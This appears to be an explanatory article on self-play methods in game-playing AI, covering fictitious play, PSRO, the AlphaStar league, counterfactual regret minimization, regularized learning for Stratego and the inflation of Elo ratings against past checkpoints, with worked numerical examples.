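Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Her proof allowed for very slow progress, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the averages approach equilibrium as quickly in every such game as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a slower case, but it depended on an unhelpful way of breaking ties between equally good moves. Wang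 then built a ten-move game, with no ties after the first round, in which a tenfold improvement takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that the slowdown has no limit by constructing, for any whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which a tenfold improvement takes about 10^k times as many rounds. For k = 4, the game needs only 20 moves. They designed these games to be slow, so the result doesn't mean that poker or StarCraft behaves this way, but a designer can learn very little from Robinson's theorem alone about how long to train.

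The theorem also applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play converges in some other games, including those in which all players receive the same payoff, but it does not always converge.

### Fictitious self-play and prioritized sampling

Nobody can write out a payoff table for all the policies in a large video game. Fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver introduced in 2015, therefore replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning. The original version kept separate memories of the agent's own behaviour and its opponents'. Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler version that is now common. It needs a simulator, a learning rule and a pool of checkpoints. It draws an opponent from the pool uniformly at random for each game, and occasionally adds a copy of the learner to the pool. If the pool holds equal numbers of rock, paper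 and scissors players, the learner faces an even mixture of the three, so training doesn't push it to cycle from one to the next.

Robinson's theorem doesn't fully apply here. It assumes exact best responses, and its guarantee is for the average of all past play, whereas the agent put to use is usually the latest checkpoint. Uniform sampling also wastes games on opponents that the learner already beats every time. A variant called δ-uniform self-play reduces this waste by dropping the oldest fraction δ of the pool. A rare weakness can also go uncorrected. If the learner always loses to one checkpoint in a hundred and beats all the others, its average win rate is already 99%, and fixing the weakness would add at most one percentage point.

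DeepMind's answer, in its StarCraft program AlphaStar, was prioritized fictitious self-play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, keep a running estimate of the learner's win rate x against every checkpoint in the pool, and choose opponent B with

probability of B = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), summed over all checkpoints C.

They use two weightings. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so when p is large. The other, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. For a pool of four:

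| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

The first weighting pushes the learner to improve its worst result instead of its average. But in the last row, the learner spends three quarters of its games against an opponent that nearly always wins and may teach it little. AlphaStar switches struggling agents to the second weighting for this reason. Both weightings depend on up-to-date win rates. An opponent gets no games when the learner's measured win rate against it is 100%, so if the learner forgets how to beat it, training won't correct the mistake until the win rate is measured again. AlphaStar used separate machines to measure win rates continuously.

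In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) tested the method in a simulated chase with three pursuers and one evader. Their agents played half their episodes against the latest opponent and half against past ones, chosen with the weighting (1 − x)², where x was a score that also counted the speed of capture. Pursuers from this prioritized training caught an evader from latest-only training in 93.3% of 10,000 episodes. Pursuers from latest-only training caught it in 50.9%, although they had trained with this kind of evader. Against the evader from prioritized training, the prioritized pursuers succeeded in 88.4% of episodes and the latest-only pursuers in 22.5%.

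### Policy-space response oracles

Prioritized sampling looks only at how the learner does against each opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also use the opponents' results against each other. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one or more policies, which may be random, and repeats four steps:

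1. Play the agents in the population against each other and record the average payoffs in a table. This is the meta-game, in which choosing an agent is the move.
2. Compute a mixture of agents from the table, often its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 1 to fill in its results.

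Here is one iteration with invented numbers. The population consists of A, B and C, and each entry gives the average payoff to the agent on the left:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The equilibrium mixture plays A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and all three agents average 0 against it. Training against this mixture produces D, which scores +0.5 against A, +0.1 against B and −0.3 against C. D's average against the mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, so the mixture's exploitability is at least 0.26.

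With D in the table, the equilibrium changes to 60% D, 30% B and 10% C, and A drops out. The next agent will therefore train against a different set of opponents than it would under the other rules (the prioritized row assumes that it starts as a copy of D and that no game is drawn):

| Share of training games, rounded | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fictitious self-play | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
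| Prioritized, (1 − x)² | 7% | 22% | 45% | 27% |
| PSRO with equilibrium | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

C is the only agent that beats D, so prioritized sampling chooses it most often. PSRO chooses it only 10% of the time, because C loses so heavily to B that a sensible opponent would rarely use it. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the simpler methods are special cases of PSRO. If the mixture puts all its weight on the latest agent, PSRO becomes iterated best response, the procedure that cycled above. If it weights all the agents equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play.

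PSRO grew out of an older method called double oracle, which computes exact best responses and always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. PSRO's learned responses are only approximate, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that they need a great deal of data and may be poor in complex tasks. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the games needed to fill the table as the largest part of the method's computation. With K policies for each of n players, the table has K^n entries, so 100 policies per player make 10,000 entries for two players and 100 million for four. The guarantees for equilibrium mixtures no longer hold with more than two players or without zero-sum payoffs, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019).

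Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO, and a parallel version that does without the table, on two games. In a laser-tag game, pairs of agents that had learned together, without any special choice of opponents, earned about 20 points between them on one map. When they played with agents from other training runs, the total fell to under 6, a loss of 72%. The loss was 15% for the parallel version of PSRO. In Leduc poker, which has only six cards, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play but ended up higher. PSRO won more against a set of fixed bots. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that PSRO loses precision because it mixes whole policies, picking one at the start of the game, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average strategy for each decision.

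### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and see only what their own units can see. Each player controls one of three races, each with its own units. AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained for 44 days in a league of 12 learners that together saved almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

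Vinyals and colleagues gave the learners three different jobs:

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, prioritized; 15% players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or past versions if the current ones are too strong | All past players, prioritized |
| When they save a copy | At regular intervals | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |
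| Return to the human-imitating network | Never | After every saved copy | After 25% of saved copies |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, even if it uses a trick that would fail against anyone else. Its saved copy then joins the pool, and prioritized sampling makes the main agents play against it until they stop losing to it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Resetting an exploiter to the human-imitating network lets it look for a new weakness instead of refining the last one.

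To see what each part added, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with one race. The first set had no exploiters and varied only the main agents' opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
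| Half latest, half prioritized | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play finished within 21 Elo points of the best mix and far ahead of both methods that used only past versions, so a designer looking only at ratings might have kept it. The right-hand column shows its forgetting. At a typical point in training, the agent won less than half its games against at least one earlier version. Adding prioritized games removed most of this forgetting without lowering the agent's Elo rating.

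The second set added the exploiters to the best mix:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is a league's expected score against a rival league when both use their best mixture of agents. Both kinds of exploiter improved this score and the Elo rating. However, 20 of the 57 agents used for the Elo tests were league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favored leagues that trained with such agents.

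The main agents rarely formed rock-paper-scissors cycles with each other. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 200 cycles made up only of main agents, compared with about 3 million that included at least one exploiter. They counted a cycle when each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. Exploiters made up three-quarters of the learners, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference.

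Human games mattered even more than the choice of opponents. Without any human data, AlphaStar reached an Elo of 149 in these experiments, well below the 936 it reached through imitation alone. Exploiters can add variety to the league only if they find different strategies, and random exploration almost never finds them in StarCraft. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the league at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate of training and 1/73 of its rate of generating games. The agents kept improving, but within five days they all played in much the same way. The team restored some variety by starting agents from six networks, each trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.

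### OpenAI Five's mix

OpenAI Five, which plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2 and went on to beat professionals, used no exploiters and no human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the games against past versions were meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few tricks to beat its last version and forgets how to play against other opponents.

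Every past version i has a quality score q_i, and the system draws it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every ten training iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version loses to the current agent, its score changes to

q_i − 0.01 / (N × p_i),

where N is the size of the pool. If it wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by p_i gives rarely chosen versions a larger correction, which makes up for how seldom they play. While the agent improves quickly, older versions lose their scores and nearly disappear from training. When progress slows, the agent meets a much wider range of them. One weakness of the rule is that scores never rise. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version with a low score, that version becomes more likely to return only as the scores of the others fall.

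### When plain self-play does as well

AlphaZero may have succeeded without training against past opponents because of the games it played. The OpenAI team associates cycles with simultaneous moves and hidden information, which chess and Go don't have. In the "spinning top" account of games, cycles also become rarer as play gets stronger.

Plain self-play can also do better in a game that has hidden information. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared training opponents in Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, which took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop. Patwa then seated it with three copies of a scripted bot for 1,000 games, where an even player would win 25%. These are the results for PPO, the strongest of the learning methods in the study:

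| Training opponents | Win rate against random bots | Against simple bots | Against the strongest bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Only the strongest bot | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current policy gave the best results in every column, including a higher win rate against the strongest bot than training against that bot. Patwa attributes this to the current policy always exposing mistakes the learner is still making. Old checkpoints make mistakes the learner has already learned to punish, so games against them use up a small training budget.

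The lead over checkpoint training is small, though. With 1,000 games per test, the difference between 43.5% and 40.6% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce it. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single difference, because the current policy also led in all three columns with a second learning method, by 4 to 6 points. But each result comes from a single training run, and repeated runs might differ by more than the sampling error in the test games.

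The lead may also have a simpler explanation, which is a difference in the amount of training data. When the current policy fills all four seats, the learner trains on the decisions made in all of them, but seats filled by checkpoints contribute no training data. Checkpoint training therefore learned from fewer decisions over the same number of games, so some of its deficit may be unrelated to stale opponents.

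These results don't show what would happen in longer training. At the length of a typical random game, 320,000 games come to roughly 24 million decisions, while AlphaStar's small experiments ran for 10 billion steps. Patwa expects that a variety of past opponents might make the agent more robust over a longer run. The benefit in AlphaStar's experiments was also in robustness, and it hardly showed in the ratings. Games against scripted bots probably wouldn't reveal it either, for the same reason, since the bots don't look for weaknesses. Playing the finished Big 2 agents against their own old checkpoints would take little compute and would show whether they had started to forget.

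## Self-play when information is hidden

AlphaZero's search gives every position a single value. This works in chess because a position is worth the same under perfect play no matter how the players reached it. Poker positions have no such fixed value, because whether a call is good depends on what the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

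### A bet that may be a bluff

In a tiny invented poker game, two players each put one chip into the pot. The first player, the bettor, looks at a card that is equally likely to win or lose, then either gives up the pot or bets another chip. If the bettor bets, the second player, the caller, either folds or adds a chip to see the card. Betting a winning card never hurts, so we can assume the bettor always does it. The bettor then only has to choose how often to bluff with a losing card, and the caller how often to call.

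| Bluffs with a losing card | Share of bets that are bluffs | Average gain from calling instead of folding | Bettor's average per hand against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| One time in three | 25% | 0 | +0.33 |
| Always | 50% | +1 | 0 |

In all three rows, the caller sees a bet and a pot of three chips. Yet calling loses one chip on average in the first row and wins one on average in the last. The difference comes entirely from how the bettor would play a losing card, whether or not the bettor holds one.

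Best responses also cycle here. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller should always call. Then the bettor should never bluff, so the caller should always fold, and the bettor should go back to always bluffing. In equilibrium the bettor bluffs one time in three and the caller calls two times in three. A bluff then wins two chips a third of the time and loses one chip two-thirds of the time, so it breaks even on average. Good play therefore requires randomizing in the right proportions. A program that always picks its top-rated move, as AlphaZero does in matches, can't play this equilibrium.

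### Counterfactual regret minimization

The standard way to compute these proportions is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It treats each information state separately. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision, such as their own cards and all the bets so far. CFR starts from any policy and repeats four steps:

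1. For each action in each information state, calculate what it would have earned on average against the opponent's current policy.
2. Subtract what the player's current mix of actions earned there. The difference is the action's regret, which is positive if the player should have chosen it more often.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this information state if the player were trying to reach it. (This "if" is the counterfactual part.) Add the result to a running total.
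4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals.

Suppose the caller starts by calling half the time, and the bettor bluffs every time in round 1 and never in rounds 2 and 3. In round 1, calling earns 1, folding earns 0 and the caller's mix earns 0.5, so the regrets are +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. The caller therefore always calls in round 2, but each call now loses a chip. The bettor bets only half the time, so folding's total regret rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, to 0. The caller calls again in round 3, and folding's total rises to 0.5, equal to calling's. In round 4 the caller returns to calling half the time. A best response would have switched entirely to folding after round 2.

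CFR's policies can still swing from round to round, as in fictitious play, but in two-player zero-sum games their average approaches a Nash equilibrium, usually much faster than fictitious play's does. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks. After 512 rounds, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.10 and CFR 0.011. A later version of CFR that gives less weight to early rounds reached 0.0004.

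In its basic form, CFR goes through the whole game in every iteration. That is practical for phantom tic-tac-toe, with its six million information states, but not for no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet almost any amount.

### Poker programs that search

The first programs to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em combined CFR with search during play. Before a match, Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used CFR to solve a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. During the match, it solved the rest of the current hand again in finer detail.

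Solving the rest of a hand on its own is risky, because the solution assumes that the opponent played the earlier rounds in a certain way. An opponent who knows this can play those rounds differently and arrive with stronger cards than the solution assumes. Libratus guarded against this by adding an extra choice at the start of the part it was solving. Instead of playing on, the imagined opponent could take roughly what their cards would have earned against the original strategy. The new strategy then had to prevent the opponent from gaining much by playing on, whatever cards they held.

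At each decision, DeepStack used CFR to look a limited distance ahead instead of solving the whole game in advance. A neural network estimated what every possible hand was worth beyond that point. The network had learned from poker situations that DeepStack had solved itself. Amii, the Alberta institute behind DeepStack, reports that the program beat professionals over 44,000 hands, by a margin too large to be explained by luck.

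ReBeL, from Brown and colleagues at Facebook in 2020, turned this into a self-play loop like AlphaZero's. Its positions are public belief states, which combine what both players can see with the probability of each hand either player might hold. A position described this way has a value again. In the small game above, if a bet is a bluff with probability p, the caller's best choice is worth the larger of 4p − 1 and 0. ReBeL uses search to solve the next part of the game from a public belief state, then uses the result as a training target for its value network.

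Hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, so a computer can easily keep a probability for each one. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, then moves them one at a time to find and capture the opponent's flag. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at over 10^33. No computer could store a probability for each, let alone update them all after every move.

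*A Regularization-Based Approach to Public Belief State Search for Adversarial Games* (Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues, 2026) introduced Gravel, a program that replaces the older safeguards with regularization, the technique described next. In poker, Gravel did significantly better than ReBeL against Slumbot, a standard opponent, using a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search. But it also relies on public belief states, so it should run into the same limit in Stratego.

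### Regularized learning

A policy-gradient method, such as REINFORCE, doesn't need the list of hidden states. It plays games and makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. The resulting policy can be random, but in plain self-play it tends to cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling at the right proportions. Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from some reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough, the policy spirals in to a single point instead of cycling.

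DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash (2022) used a form of this called regularized Nash dynamics. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* divides it into three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that players pay for departing from a reference policy. When the agent plays a move with probability π and the reference has probability ρ, the agent loses α × log(π/ρ) and the opponent gains the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum.
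2. Train by self-play until the policies settle in this changed game.
3. Make the result the new reference policy and start again.

If α is 0.2, playing a move twice as often as the reference lowers the reward by 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, where a win is worth 1. This penalty makes the solution of the changed game differ from the true equilibrium. But each solution becomes the next reference, and in theory the sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The final policy can be played directly, whereas CFR and fictitious play require averaging all the earlier policies. DeepNash used no tree search, a method that Google DeepMind (2022) considered impossible to scale to Stratego.

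Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, puts the penalty and a limit on each change into a single update. In each information state, the new policy is the π that maximizes

Σ π(a) q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The first term rewards high-value actions. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the "magnet", with strength α. The third keeps it close to the current policy π_t, and a larger η allows a larger step.

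Suppose the caller in the small poker game calls 50% of the time, the magnet's calling rate is also 50%, and the bettor always bluffs, so calling is worth 1 more than folding. With α = 0.1, one update raises the caller's rate to 71% if η = 1, but only to 52% if η = 0.1. A best response would always call.

The magnet also shifts the point where learning settles. These are the rates at which both players' updates would stop changing their policies, calculated from the formula with 50–50 magnets:

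| α | Bluffing rate | Calling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 67% |
| True equilibrium | 33% | 67% |

A small α gives nearly the right answer but does less to stop the cycling, so the steps have to be small as well. The practical solution is to start with a large α and reduce it during training.

For poker-like games, the older convergence proofs rely on counterfactual values, while policy-gradient methods use the ordinary average return from a decision onward. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularized equilibrium through self-play. The guarantee is for the best policy found during training, which may not be the final one. It also applies to the game with the regularization penalty included,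 whose equilibrium can differ from that of the original game, as in the table.

### Ataraxos: large steps first, small steps later

Sokota and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) used these ideas to build Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat the most successful human player in 2025. Its two networks learn together from scratch by self-play. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, with each choice depending on the pieces already placed. The move network then plays the game, and the result trains both networks.

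For each move used in training, the move network's policy loss is

−min(r × δ, clip(r) × δ) + 0.1 × KL(π, π_t) + α × KL(π, ρ).

δ is the move's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the network expected, and r is the move's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network gains nothing by changing a probability further than that in one update. The other two terms are the two penalties from magnetic mirror descent. The magnet picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

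Ataraxos reduces both α and the learning rate, which scales the changes to the network's weights, as training goes on. At iteration n, α is 0.05 / n^0.3. The learning rate is 0.5 / n^1.1, with an upper limit of 0.0001 and a lower limit of 0.000005. The whole run took about 42,000 iterations:

| Iteration | α | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
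| 40,000 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

Early in training, the policy is poor and can improve a lot through big changes, and a strong penalty keeps those changes from setting off a cycle. Later, a strong penalty would hold back a good policy, so the penalty has to weaken, and smaller steps keep learning stable instead. Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to an energy reserve. Lowering it too slowly left the program weaker than it could have been. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved quickly but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

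Unlike AlphaZero, Ataraxos doesn't search during training. Sokota and colleagues tried it, but the better moves didn't make up for the extra time each game took. They train the move network only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This made each iteration about 2.5 times as fast, and the network also learned more from the same number of games, for reasons they can't yet explain.

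The learned set-ups matter too. In a single test run that used random set-ups instead, the program improved much less. Random set-ups are weak, and training on them also makes the move network worse at guessing its opponents' hidden pieces.

### Searching without listing the possibilities

After self-play, Sokota and colleagues train a third network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It predicts them one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so it can produce a plausible complete arrangement without listing the alternatives. Before each move in a match, Ataraxos then does the following:

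1. It draws about 1,000 / (number of legal moves) possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, it plays the move and then 39 more, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's values for the final positions to get a value q for each move.
4. It draws its move at random with probabilities proportional to (e^q × ρ^α × π^β)^(1/(α + β)), where π is the move network's probability, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02.

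The last step is one more update of magnetic mirror descent, with β in place of 1/η. It applies only to the current decision, so it can be larger than a training update, which also affects how the network plays elsewhere. If two moves start out equally likely and one is worth 0.01 more, it ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the other. If it is worth 0.1 more, it ends up about 94 times as likely.

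| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2148 |
| Search without the magnet | 2174 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network | 1733 |

By the Elo formula, the search should score about 67 points in 100 games against the move network alone. That is a small gain compared with AlphaGo Zero's 2,000 Elo, although Sokota and colleagues warn that randomness in Stratego can make rating gaps look smaller than they are. A single update can also improve the policy only by a limited amount, however long the search runs. The effects of the magnet and the belief network are uncertain because the error ranges overlap with that of the full search.

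The last row shows clearly that searching without the penalty for leaving the move network makes the program far worse than not searching at all. In the search, the move network plays both sides, so the highest-valued move may exploit a quirk of that network that other opponents don't share. The beliefs have a similar weakness because they come from self-play games, and people may arrange their pieces differently. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar play.

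Training was also far cheaper than DeepNash's:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The figure for DeepNash's training time comes from one developer's memory, so its cost is a rough estimate. Part of the saving comes from a fast simulator, which runs about 10 million Stratego moves per second on one H100, Nvidia's data-center chip, but this doesn't explain why Ataraxos needed only a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

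### Are simple methods enough?

Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate Ataraxos's exploitability, so Rudolph, Sokota and colleagues tested the general approach in smaller games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, they were testing the field's long-held belief that methods built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients when information is hidden.

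They chose five games: liar's dice, and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, a 3×3 game of Hex with hidden moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states. Leduc poker, the usual test game, has 936, and a program can do well there by learning a few situations very precisely. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods:

- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO
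- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR
- regularized Nash dynamics
- three general policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG

PPO limits how far each update can change the policy and gives a bonus for random play. PPG is a variant of PPO. Each method got 50 randomly chosen settings per game, with three runs of 10 million steps for each setting. The best five settings then got ten new runs each, so that a lucky run in the first round couldn't decide the result. The total was 7,000 runs.

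The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and regularized Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was far behind in every game. In each of the four board games, about nine in ten of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability above 0.7, and the median setting was close to 1, which means a best response wins nearly every game. In one version of dark hex, several PSRO settings reached a Nash equilibrium in some runs but not in others. In a separate check of the code, magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in the other version of dark hex. At 0.14, a best response would score about 57 points in 100 games.

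The simple methods matched or beat the more elaborate neural ones, but magnetic mirror descent didn't come close to solving phantom tic-tac-toe. Its exploitability there was 0.14, hundreds of times the 0.0004 that the improved version of CFR reached without a neural network. CFR has the advantage in games small enough to go through completely, but Stratego is too large for that.

Earlier researchers may have underrated PPO because they set its bonus for random play too low. The bonus has much the same effect as the magnet, and it worked best at strengths between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which suits single-agent tasks.

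Rudolph and colleagues expected the game-theoretic methods to lose, which could have led them to tune those methods less carefully. However, they gave each method the same number of settings and published every run. They also tried training each of PSRO's best responses for about 20 times as long, without increasing the total amount of training, and the results got worse. But they tested only one version each of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR, out of dozens, and four of the five games are very similar. Preliminary tests also suggested that all seven methods keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

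## Rating an agent against its own past versions

Nobody can calculate exploitability for a game as large as Go or Stratego, so most training runs use a measure that takes less computation. They save checkpoints, play them against each other and plot the resulting Elo ratings as a curve. The curve nearly always rises, often much faster than the agent improves, because the opponents are all similar versions of the same agent.

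### Promotion tests

AlphaGo Zero promoted a new checkpoint only if it won a match against the current best one. According to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019), a paper on Facebook's Go program, the match was held after every 1,000 training steps, and the new network had to win at least 55% of 400 games. KataGo's test was looser, requiring 100 wins in 200 games.

The 55% threshold was meant to keep lucky networks out. How well each test does this follows from the binomial distribution:

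| New network's true score against the current one | True gain in Elo | Chance of winning 220 of 400 | Chance of winning 100 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 52% | 14 | 12% | 74% |
| 55% | 35 | 52% | 93% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | Over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's test almost never accepts a clearly weaker network, but it also rejects a small real improvement about seven times in eight. KataGo's test accepts most small improvements, but also some weaker networks. AlphaZero dropped the test, apparently without harm. Tian and colleagues trained one small network with AlphaGo Zero's method and another with AlphaZero's, each for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won all 100 games between them. They attribute the result to the time AlphaZero saves by not waiting for tests to finish.

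A project that also uses the promotion match as a rating tends to overstate its progress. A network with a true gain of 14 Elo points can pass AlphaGo Zero's test only by scoring at least 55%, so the chart records a gain of at least 35 points. If training has stalled and every new network is exactly as strong as the last, about one in 39 still passes by chance. After 3,900 tests, the chart would show around 100 promotions and a rise of at least 3,500 points. It could never show a decline, because networks that do worse are left off.

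### A chain of small gains

Ratings can inflate even when every match result is accurate. Suppose a run produces ten new versions, and each beats the one before it 55% of the time. Each version then gains 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points, over the last, for a total of 349. Under the Elo formula, that gives the newest version an expected score of 88% against the original.

The formula multiplies the odds from each step. A 55% score means odds of 1.22 to 1, so ten such steps give 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4 to 1. Real players may not follow this pattern. If the newest version plays the original and scores 70%, the gap between them is 147 points, and the chain of ratings has overstated it by a factor of 2.4.

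The size of the error depends on how many links the chain has. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have found a gap of 147 points. Tian and colleagues call ratings built from consecutive versions "inflated" partly for this reason. They rated their main training run twice, once with a version from every 50,000 training steps and once with a version from every 25,000, and the denser chain gave the same networks higher ratings.

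### Leela Zero against an opponent that stayed the same

Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero, published ratings of this kind, starting from 0 for random play. In 2018 a Go player, chut, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, asked a forum why the program's rating was near 12,000 when the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the top professionals was below 5,000. The replies turned to a series of test matches that Leela Zero's networks had played against ELF v0, a network from Facebook that didn't change during this period:

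| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's listed rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead | Rating this implies for ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 375 | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 | 12,382 |

ELF's implied rating rose by 1,184 points from May to August, although ELF itself did not change. If the ratings were accurate, the August ELF would have won about 999 games in 1,000 against the identical May version. Leela Zero's listed rating rose by 1,506 points over the same months, but ELF's lead shrank by only 322, so roughly one point in five was a gain against ELF. One forum user had already estimated from the matches up to July that the ratings were inflated by a factor of about five. Leela Zero switched to a larger network between the two July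 rows. Its listed rating rose by 38 points, while its results against ELF got worse by 68.

These win rates come from real matches, but the factor of five is rough. ELF is a single opponent, and Leela Zero may have improved more against others. Another user suspected that successive versions had kept weaknesses that ELF could exploit. But Wu notes that Leela Zero trained partly on games by ELF's networks, which should have helped it catch up. The lead also depended on thinking time. When Tian and colleagues gave both programs 50 seconds per move, their early ELF network beat a Leela Zero version from late April by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 points.

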